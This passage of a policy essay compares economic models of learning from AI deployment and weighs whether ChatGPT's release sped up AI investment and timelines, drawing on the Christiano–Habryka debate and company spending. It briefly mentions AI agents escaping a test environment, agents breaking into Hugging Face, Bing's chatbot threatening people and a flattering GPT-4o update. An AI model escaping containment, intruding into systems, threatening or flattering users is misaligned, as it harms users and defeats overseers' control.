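| All users can stop | below 0.39 | never | above 0.39 |
| Half of users can stop | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.31 | above 0.31 |
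| No users can stop | below 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.29 | above 0.29 |

Gans's draft puts the last limit at 0.33 instead of 0.29. But at a probability of 0.3, even the best partial start loses about 0.07, which society can avoid by not starting.

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more careful and pessimists a little bolder. A society that puts the probability of harm at 0.2 would adopt AI everywhere if it could learn nothing, but if it can learn, it does better to start with about 69 per cent of people. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, the need to learn from real use turns the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaves no reason to delay. That holds when adoption is reversible, but Gans's own results give an optimistic society a reason to hold back when it is irreversible.

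### When time teaches too

Gans wrote partly in response to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT, who had reached a much more cautious conclusion. Their paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. They assume that society learns about this risk as time passes, no matter how few sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster makes one seem a little less likely, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows.

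In their worked example, the initial probability of a future disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster that does occur arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. By their formula, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

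In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only if it could do large damage. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. In sectors where the technology would still be worth more than the harm it does, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

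These numbers are illustrations, and the authors ask readers to interpret the conclusions with caution. They differ from Gans mainly in what they assume about learning. They defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without using it widely, and they leave for future work the case where early adoption itself produces knowledge.

Gans calls their kind of learning "lab learning", and in his model it can make waiting better than adopting immediately. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.2, adoption is irreversible, and laboratory tests have a 50% chance of finding the harm, if there is any, before the second period. Waiting for the tests and then adopting AI unless they find harm is worth 0.45, while immediate adoption by everyone is worth 0.38.

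Developers learn in both ways at once, so the useful question is how much use adds to what tests would have found anyway. Let *λ* be the chance that tests find the harm during the first period. If society can reverse adoption, and would adopt after clean tests, then starting at once beats waiting only when

*μd* − *b* < *δμ*(*d* − *b*)(1 − *λ*)

The left side is the expected loss in the first period, and the right side is the value of catching harms that the tests would have missed. At a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.2 and the value is 0.81 times the share of harms that tests miss. Immediate use is therefore justified if tests would find the harm less than about three times in four. Better tests weaken the case for early release even when real use still reveals more than they do.

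Gans points out that laboratory tests are good at detecting direct effects but poor at detecting effects that depend on how people respond. A laboratory can check whether a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not whether a generation of students will lose interest in writing or learn more with the chatbot as a patient tutor. By the same reasoning, laboratory tests are a reasonable way to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, since that depends mainly on the model. The argument for learning from deployment is therefore strongest for slow social effects, which are rarely the dangers that people who worry about AGI have in mind.

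Preparing for harm also reduces the value of learning about it early. If better defences cut the damage in Gans's example from 4 to 2, then at a probability of 0.2 the value of learning by universal use falls from 0.54 to 0.18. Gans concludes that a society that plans to invest heavily in limiting harm has less need to speed up adoption in order to learn. In this model, more adaptation makes learning less valuable and vice versa, although advocates of early release often present the two as separate benefits.

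### Testing on a few people

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; first circulated in 2023) centres its model on the size of the first release. A developer can sell an AI system to a limited number of people, see what happens, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. In the model, the chance of learning something rises with the number of users and reaches certainty at a number that may be far smaller than the whole population.

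That assumption makes a large difference to Gans's example. Suppose a trial on 1 per cent of people would reveal the harm for certain. At a probability of harm of 0.3, the trial has an expected loss of 0.002 in the first period and the same expected gain of 0.63 in the second, so it is worth about 0.63, compared with 0.43 for universal use. Even if none of the trial's users could ever stop, its value would fall by less than 0.01. Immediate universal use beats the trial only when the probability of harm is below 0.25, the same threshold as for a society that learns nothing. Learning is therefore a good reason to run the trial, but not to release more widely.

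A small trial of a popular chatbot can reveal all but the rarest faults, but it won't reveal effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the product, such as a change in how schools teach.

Guerreiro and his co-authors also ask who should choose the size of the trial. The developer in their model collects the revenue, bears little of the harm to others, and expects less harm than the rest of society does. It therefore sometimes skips a test that society would want, and sometimes tests on more people than it should. Taxing harm after it happens doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a product will probably do $100 million of damage, its developer expects $10 million, and selling it is worth $50 million. A developer that has to pay for the damage will still release the product, because it expects to pay only $10 million. A tax based on expected damage could correct for this optimism, but the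 regulator would need to know what the developer believes, which the developer would have a reason to misreport.

They propose that the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether it can be released more widely. They quote a 2025 interview in which Altman argued that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Their policy would still allow learning from deployment, but it would restrict the release, and the regulator would judge the results instead of the company. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real example of such a trial, although Anthropic chose the limits itself.

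The model assumes that the developer can withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so there is no reason to run a trial. That seems too pessimistic, because even if the first thousand users can't give the system up, what happens to them can persuade a regulator not to let a million others start using it.

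### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting, as in Acemoglu and Lensman, with learning by doing, as in Gans and Guerreiro. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale back down. Scaling up reveals something about the technology's dangers, and so does the passage of time at a fixed scale. The company cares less than society does about bad outcomes, or gains more from good ones. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company's preferences differ from society's, or what the company has learned privately.

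The recommended policy is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the growth it would choose if it ran the company itself with the information it has. The company may go more slowly without penalty.

For example, a regulator might decide that the largest training run should no more than triple this year, even if a company wants a tenfold increase. Next year the regulator might allow a fivefold increase if things go well, or no increase if the company's agents escape from a test environment. The company's own researchers might also find something alarming and stop at one and a half times the current size. The regulator should accept that, because a company that tolerates more risk than society does and still slows down has probably seen a reason that society would share.

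That last point explains why a cap does well in the worst case. The regulator can't see everything the company knows, but it can be fairly sure which way the company will err. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society a better result than an adjustable cap across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows it to have. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the adjustable cap is one a regulator would never want to abandon halfway through. This matters because companies that expect a government to drop a rule will plan accordingly.

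The policy guarantees only that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the company using what the regulator itself knows. If the regulator knows little, the cap may be far too high or too low. The policy also requires the regulator to see the evidence from each increase in scale, and a company can hide incidents inside its own laboratories. The paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

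The model is also limited by its single scale, which can stand for either deployment or development. For AI these are separate decisions, and a cap on sales would not stop a company from training a much stronger AI model. A cap on development would still let the company learn from the AI model it already sells. If scaling up is dangerous mainly because nobody can undo it, and a stronger AI model is harder to take back than a wider release of a weak one, then the limit belongs on development. That would also leave more time to learn from each AI model before the next one is finished.

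Koh and Sanguanmoo add another reason to go slowly. They consider a dangerous technology that can become safe when researchers find a remedy or governments build the right institutions, but is harder to make safe at a larger scale. Waiting then reduces the danger as well as revealing it, and the same kind of cap is still the best policy.

### How well does AI fit the models?

Some AI releases are easier to undo than others. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. It had more trouble removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an intermediate case, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots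 even after teachers find that they harm learning.

Withdrawing a product does not erase the knowledge that it is possible, and rivals who have seen a chatbot succeed will go on building their own after the original disappears. So even a product that its developer can switch off in an afternoon belongs between the "all" and "none" rows of the table. If half of its effects are permanent, the highest probability of harm at which everyone should start at once falls from 0.39 to 0.25, and learning no longer raises that limit.

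In practice, developers choose when to release AI and customers decide what to do with it, whereas in Gans's model society chooses how many people use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. Tewari, a venture investor, counts only the firm's own profits. If a system installed today would capture 30 per cent of later improvements, and the firm sees an 80 per cent chance that installing one next year will be profitable, then faster progress gives the firm more reason to wait, leaving aside what it would learn by using the system. A developer that releases models faster may therefore get more pilots and less of the deep, everyday use from which society would learn most.

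### Is silence good news?

Gans treats a period without observed harm as evidence of safety, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely people were to notice any harm. Gans assumes that if AI is harmful and everyone uses it, society will certainly find out. Suppose instead that the chance of finding out is only one in ten, because the harm is slow or hidden, or because nobody is looking. If the probability of harm was 30 per cent to begin with, a period without observed harm lowers it only to about 28 per cent, which is still too high to justify continuing. Starting from 30 per cent, early universal use is worthwhile only if it would reveal the harm at least 47 per cent of the time.

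People can easily mistake weak evidence for strong evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now seems premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught us a great deal. That version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, and in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove the letter right, and the damage was small compared with the disasters some of its supporters feared. But the three years without significant harm had provided little evidence of what agents that strong would do, since for most of that time no such agents existed.

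In Gans's model, the danger is the same in both periods, so whatever society learns in the first applies fully to the second. With AI, the system in the second period is different and stronger, so a clean record for this year's chatbot removes only part of the doubt about the safety of next year's agent.

### When the first mistake is very large

In Gans's example the damage is four times the benefit, a loss that a society can survive. If the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, society should accept a probability of harm of at most 0.1 per cent without learning, or 0.19 per cent with learning and full reversibility. However large the damage, the chance to learn never raises the acceptable risk by more than a factor of 1 + *δ*, or 1.9 here.

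More periods would make learning more valuable, because society could use a harmless technology for longer. If the periods continued forever with the same discount factor, learning could raise the acceptable early risk by a factor approaching ten, to about 1 per cent in this example. An advocate who thinks AI will bring centuries of benefits can reasonably accept more early risk than the two-period model allows. But every version of the model depends on society surviving the first period able to act on what it learned, so learning about a catastrophe that nobody can stop has no value.

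Advocates of iterative deployment can answer that this is why they want to start with weak systems, which can't do damage on that scale. This is a good answer for a weak system's direct effects. But none of these models accounts for its indirect effects, such as the money and interest it brings to the development of stronger systems.

### The cost that the models leave out

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at a fixed rate whether or not anyone uses it. In Gans's model, it doesn't improve at all. In both, adoption can do harm only through the technology that people adopt, and a company can't use its earnings from one step to fund the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also leaves out this funding effect, though it comes closest because a larger scale can make harm harder to repair.

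The effect is easy to add to Gans's example. Let *c* be the expected cost, in today's terms, of bringing a dangerous successor closer by using AI now. Universal use with full reversibility is then worthwhile when

*μ* < ((1 + *δ*)*b* − *c*) / (*d* + *δb*)

At a 0.3 probability of harm from the present product, early use was worth 0.43, so it stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds that. If the harm from a successor disaster would be 1,000 times the benefit of one period, raising the probability of that disaster by about 1 in 2,300 cancels the whole gain. If *c* is above 1.9, releasing the present product isn't justified, however unlikely it is to cause harm.

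If the lessons of early use instead make the successor safer, *c* is negative, and a reduction of 1 in 2,300 in the chance of the same disaster would double the gain. An advocate and a critic of early release could agree on every number in Gans's model, including the probability that today's product is harmful, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about *c*. Its value depends on how much early products speed up development and on how many of their lessons still apply to later systems. Acemoglu and Lensman's result suggests that the speedup could matter a great deal. If early adoption makes a dangerous technology improve faster, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, then each early sale strengthens the case for holding back later ones.

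## Did early products raise investment and shorten timelines?

In Gans's example, *c* stands for the danger of bringing a stronger successor closer. Critics of early release think this danger is large. In their view, a popular product brings attention and revenue, which attract capital, rivals and skilled people, and the extra computing power and research then bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

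Only some of the money and attention that early products attract speeds up AI research. Most of a chatbot's subscription revenue pays for the chips and electricity to run it, so only part reaches research. Investors excited by a chatbot may instead fund an app that writes advertisements. Some of the money and people would have arrived a few months later anyway. Well-informed people can therefore agree that ChatGPT caused a sensation and still disagree about whether it brought dangerous AI much closer.

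### Weeks or months?

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about this in early 2023, while discussing Christiano's defence of RLHF. Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it had started a contest between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

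He defended the figure by starting from total investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. He thought the total could vary by about half depending on the year, and that roughly half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, came from which products took off. For his figure to hold, ChatGPT, by far the most successful product, had to account for only 8 to 20 per cent of that amount.

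Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's decision not to scale up its language models aggressively and the release of GPT-3 had also mattered, and crediting each of them with billions would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He later conceded that this objection was partly wrong, because independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred independent causes could each move investment by $10 billion while the total typically varied by only $100 billion. Once he saw how broadly Habryka had defined investment, he was probably happy to agree, since $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total.

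He then converted the percentage into time, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. He didn't show a calculation, but a simple one gives similar numbers. If spending grows by a factor of *G* each year, raising it by a share *x* puts the industry ahead of schedule by this many years:

ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*G*)

If spending quadruples every year, an extra 2 per cent brings AI progress forward by about five days, and an extra 5 per cent by about thirteen. This assumes that the increase lasts. If it lasted for only one year, Christiano thought, the effect would be less than a week. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed progress by one to four weeks.

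Habryka kept most of this reasoning but thought that a good part of the investment ChatGPT attracted would go directly toward AGI, whereas most AI investment goes into applications that do little to advance it. He therefore weighted each dollar three to five times as heavily, which by itself raises the estimate from 1–2 weeks to 3–10 weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and he expected early investment to attract more. Together, these brought his estimate to 8–16 weeks.

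| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment in 2023 | 2 to 5 per cent | 2 to 5 per cent |
| Weight of that money compared with other AI investment | The same | 3 to 5 times as much |
| Would much of it have come anyway? | Yes, probably by the release of GPT-4 | Less likely |
| Small chance of a very large effect on the race | Not included separately | Included |
| Time by which ChatGPT shortened timelines | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

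Any estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment depends heavily on how much money would have come anyway. Christiano expected people to stop underrating language models sooner or later, so he thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than how much it had added.

GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If the boom would otherwise have started with GPT-4, and everything after it would have shifted by the same amount, ChatGPT brought dangerous AI forward by about 15 weeks, near the top of Habryka's range. The earlier toy model of delay, which assumes fivefold yearly growth after the wait, gives about eight weeks because spending would still have grown in the meantime. If growth after the wait had been 5.3-fold instead, the figure would fall to about three weeks, well within Christiano's range. No estimate of growth without ChatGPT could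 be precise enough to distinguish these two rates.

Other people in the same community doubted that a shift in a product's release date is good evidence of when dangerous AI will arrive. Some thought it a big leap to infer that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. Others thought transformative AI would arrive at least that much earlier, because earlier products bring in talent and chips earlier, and earlier AI systems then help to build their successors.

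Habryka's case also depended on how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. He argued that ChatGPT was not inevitable, since GPT-3 had long been available and no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system. The claim about RLHF was not quite right, because Google's sister company DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot it trained with human feedback, in September 2022. Meta had put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on the web in August, and Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September. None of them caused a sensation, so releasing a chatbot to the public was evidently not enough to cause one. But with so many companies trying, it seems unlikely that a good chatbot would have taken years to appear.

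Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano thought other techniques could nearly replace it, but Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten people, Habryka took it as a sign of what companies get without RLHF, though others thought Microsoft had trained it badly.

### What the companies spent

The largest technology companies publish their capital spending, meaning what they pay for buildings, servers and other long-lived equipment, so any boom should show up in their accounts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together forecast $720–740 billion for 2026, and its numbers imply about $250 billion for 2024. Anthropic's revenue figures are from the prospectus for its first public share sale, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*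 (2026).

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $150 billion | |
| 2023 | About $150 billion | $41 million |
| 2024 | About $250 billion | $386 million |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | $4.59 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (forecast) | About $33 billion in nine months |

Spending did not rise in the year after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft spent more, but Amazon was cutting back on warehouses after the pandemic. Growth began in 2024 and then accelerated. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

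OpenAI's revenue also grew quickly, though its finances are harder to follow because it is a private company. Its third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. Figures for annualised revenue, which project recent sales over a whole year, are less reliable. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. But *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives a figure of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

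These sums are far larger than any in the 2023 exchange. A $10 billion effect would be less than five days of the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026. Christiano had doubted that ChatGPT's reception raised OpenAI's valuation by as much as $10 billion. He probably underestimated the effect, since investors valued the company at about $29 billion in early 2023 and $86 billion a year later, although GPT-4 came out in between and must account for some of the increase.

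AI companies' revenue paid for only a small part of the building. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion, roughly an eighth of what the four companies spent, though the two count revenue differently. The builders mostly used profits from search, advertising, shopping and cloud computing. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report, found that the four companies invested $496.7 billion in nine months and earned $498 billion in cash from their operations. Fitzgerald's total for the same period is over $515 billion, probably because he also counts some leased equipment. Google and Meta stopped buying back their shares.

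Companies are now borrowing to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America expects capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. So if products sped up AI, they did so less by earning money than by convincing rich companies and their lenders that AI would earn money later. Such beliefs can also reverse. After third-quarter results, the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in a day, according to Business Standard.

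### Why the totals don't settle the question

The boom is evidence against ChatGPT's release only to the extent that it would not have happened without ChatGPT, and some of it clearly would have. The same four companies spent about $70 billion in 2019, so their spending was already growing by about 30 per cent a year before ChatGPT appeared. At that rate, it would have reached roughly $430 billion in 2026. The remaining $300 billion or so is a crude estimate of the spending that the earlier trend does not explain.

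Even that $300 billion is the effect of the whole AI boom, which GPT-4, Claude, Google's models and steady improvements in model capabilities all helped to cause. A company that spends $200 billion on data centres in 2026 does so because customers are waiting for AI services now. If ChatGPT had never come out, but GPT-4 or Claude had persuaded the same people a few months later, spending in 2026 might be nearly the same.

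Some of the early investment was also under negotiation before ChatGPT launched. In October 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. ChatGPT came out about six weeks later, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment that press reports put at $10 billion. ChatGPT's success may still have raised the sum or sped up the signing.

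Anthropic's fundraising gives a similar but less clear picture. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) lists $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, when the company had about 40 employees and nothing to sell. These sums suggest strong investor demand before ChatGPT, although $500 million of the second came from the crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had an unusual interest in AI risk. After ChatGPT, Anthropic raised larger sums from more conventional investors, including up to $4 billion from Amazon in September 2023 and $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

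Broader investment figures for 2023 are also mixed. Stanford's AI Index found that companies' total investment in AI fell by about a fifth that year, to $189 billion, as higher interest rates hurt start-ups and acquisitions of all kinds. Private investment in generative AI, which produces text or images, rose about eightfold to $25 billion. ChatGPT probably did more at first to redirect money than to increase it, which supports Habryka's decision to give that money extra weight. A dollar that moves from recommendation software to a language model company doesn't increase total investment, but it brings stronger language models closer.

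### Looking for a break in the trend

If ChatGPT sped up AI progress a lot, growth might have accelerated some time after November 2022. The size of the largest training runs has not grown faster since then. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. By its estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and GPT-4, which finished training before ChatGPT came out, took about 2 × 10²⁵, a more than sixfold increase per year. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶, so growth after GPT-4 was closer to three and a half times a year. These rates depend on which models one compares. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

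Clusters, the groups of connected chips that developers use for training, also grew steadily. Epoch AI's 2025 study of about 500 clusters found that the performance of the most powerful had doubled roughly every nine months since 2019, while their cost doubled every year. But companies' share of the computing power in the study rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent by 2025, while the share held by universities and governments shrank.

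A steady trend is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because staying on the trend costs more each year. A wealthy company can pay for a $5 million training run out of its research budget, but a run that costs hundreds of millions needs a business plan or a very patient investor. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest runs was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which would take it past $1 billion by 2027. Without a successful product, companies might have stopped paying at some point, and growth would have slowed. The trend would look the same whether ChatGPT had a large effect by keeping it going or had a small effect because investors would have paid anyway.

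Measures of capability do show faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but roughly every four months since 2024.

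ChatGPT is a possible cause of that break. A company that decided in early 2023 to build more data centres would have had them ready in 2024 or later, so a lag of 17 months is about what we would expect if ChatGPT were the cause. Competition had also increased by then. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, and Google had merged its research teams to build Gemini.

Reasoning models are the main rival explanation for the speed-up. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024, and Epoch AI noted that the speed-up roughly coincided with their arrival. They need less new hardware than a larger model, because most of the gain comes from extra training on problems with checkable answers and from letting the model work for longer. OpenAI had published work on training models to solve mathematical problems step by step in 2021, before it had any revenue from ChatGPT. If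 the speed-up came mainly from this method, it might have happened at about the same time with less investment.

The explanations overlap, however. Reasoning models use a lot of computing power for every answer, and developers had that power partly because they had built data centres to serve chatbot users. Customers who wanted help with programming also gave companies a reason to improve models at the tasks that METR measures. To separate the effect of the method from that of the money, we would need a company that had one without the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, comes closest. In January 2025 it released R1, a strong reasoning model, despite American limits on the chips it could buy. That suggests that the method spread easily once OpenAI had shown that it worked, though DeepSeek was also well funded.

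Searching for a break could not settle the 2023 disagreement. Before April 2024 the index was rising by about 8 points a year, so a shift of one to sixteen weeks would have moved it by 0.2 to 2.5 points. That is small compared with the jumps between successive leading models, whose release dates depend on many other things. The data could rule out a claim that ChatGPT suddenly brought AI forward by several years, but they could not rule out either man's estimate.

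### Anthropic keeps Claude to itself

Anthropic could have released a powerful chatbot before OpenAI did. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *Time*, describes how the company finished training one in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

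Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Claude back because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the choice "very commercially expensive". In a passage of the *Time* profile that *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) reproduces, he compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. On this view, companies do better in the market by taking risks than by being careful.

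The delay in releasing Claude did not prevent a race. At most it postponed one by the three to five months between the summer of 2022 and ChatGPT's release, and it may not have postponed it at all. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* notes an early 2023 *New York Times* report that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Some people in the AI safety community have guessed that OpenAI heard about Claude's abilities and that this led it to move faster, but nobody has published good evidence for this. If they are right, even an unreleased model can put pressure on a rival company.

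Amodei had also done a good deal to make the race possible. He co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he persuaded Christiano, whom he managed, to use real human feedback in the first RLHF project. Compared with those contributions, holding back one product for a few months may have had little effect on timelines.

The case is better evidence about what a developer loses by holding back a product. Anthropic lost its chance to lead the consumer market, but it took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI, and raised $81 billion in what the *Wall Street Journal* called the biggest public offering ever. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that the founders have told investors they would be prepared to make the same decision again. A company can evidently hold back a product for months and recover. But Anthropic recovered by releasing strong products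 quickly for the next three years, so its success is weak evidence about how a developer that stays cautious for longer would fare.

### Google and the release it had put off

Google had the models, chips and money before OpenAI released anything like ChatGPT. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let outsiders try only small, controlled demonstrations. Two of its chatbot researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year after failing to persuade the company to release their work, and founded Character.AI. Google's managers worried about false and offensive answers, and a chatbot also threatened the search advertising that earned most of the company's money.

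Google responded to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". In April, Google merged its two main AI research groups.

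This is the clearest evidence for the rivalry part of the chain, because the people involved described a reaction to a competitor as it happened. It also supports Habryka's view that events could have gone differently. Google could have released a chatbot in 2021 but chose not to, and without pressure it might have held off for some time longer.

But Google's research had kept pace. In April 2022 it had described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. ChatGPT may therefore have mainly led Google to release models it was going to build anyway. The merger and the growth in Google's capital spending, from about $31 billion in 2022 to a forecast $195–205 billion in 2026, suggest that its research also sped up, though by then ChatGPT was only one of many reasons.

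### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They focused on costly signals, which are actions expensive enough to show that a company or government means what it says. A press release about safety costs almost nothing, so an insincere company can publish one too. They considered Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until a rival had released a similar product a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up revenue. They contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off at other companies.

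Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to the *New York Times*, Altman told her that the paper hurt OpenAI while American regulators were investigating the company, and that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. She defended it as academic analysis. The board dismissed Altman in November and reinstated him within days, and Toner then left the board. She later said that Altman had told other directors things that weren't true to try to remove her over the paper. The board gave broader reasons for dismissing him, and the paper was only one part of the dispute.

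The quarrel drew attention to a claim that the paper did not set out to prove. Its evidence that ChatGPT set off corner-cutting was the order of events and press reports about rivals such as Google, so the wording "appeared to" is fair. The paper's argument about signals doesn't depend on that claim, because giving up revenue shows that a company is sincere even if its restraint doesn't affect the race.

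### More competitors and the politics of AI

ChatGPT could also have made AI more dangerous without speeding up its development. Habryka worried more about extra competitors than about timelines shortening by weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the specialised laboratories, and expected AI to be harder to regulate once both companies were fully committed to it.

New developers appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Musk founded xAI, former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in France, and a Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek. All three went on to publish or sell strong models. Any agreement to slow down would now have to include more companies, in more countries, than it would have in 2022. But language models were already attracting researchers and money before ChatGPT, and some of these companies would surely have been founded without it.

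Early products could have led to stronger or weaker regulation. In the 2023 discussion, someone replied to Habryka that giant companies often like rules that they can afford and small competitors can't. Such rules might slow AI down while protecting Google and Microsoft. Sudden advances might also frighten the public into demanding action. ChatGPT probably strengthened the EU's rules, but large companies also lobbied against stricter laws in Europe and California.

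Some in the safety community also argue that early products mattered less for scaring the public than for starting a race. An AI product would eventually have scared the public at about the same level of capability, whoever released it, so the date would have been different but society would have had about the same amount of warning. The race, however, would have been less intense until someone started it. This argument assumes that the public reacts to capability and not to the pace of change. The Pew polls give some reason to doubt that, since concern levelled off while the models kept improving.

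AI companies' spending commitments have made slowing down harder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and the *Wall Street Journal* puts OpenAI's commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders are counting on those payments. A long government-ordered pause would have affected mainly a few laboratories in 2022, but in 2026 it would put a large part of the stock market at risk.

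### Spending a lead late

Some advocates accept that early products shorten timelines and think it is worth it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander reconstructed their reasoning as the race argument. If the most careful developers are two years ahead of more reckless ones, they can slow down for two years at any point before the others catch up. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years with weak models, which can teach them how to stop a chatbot from saying bad words. Slowing down just before dangerous AI arrives would give them two more years with systems that can do serious harm, which is much more useful. On this reasoning, the careful developers should hurry now and slow down later.

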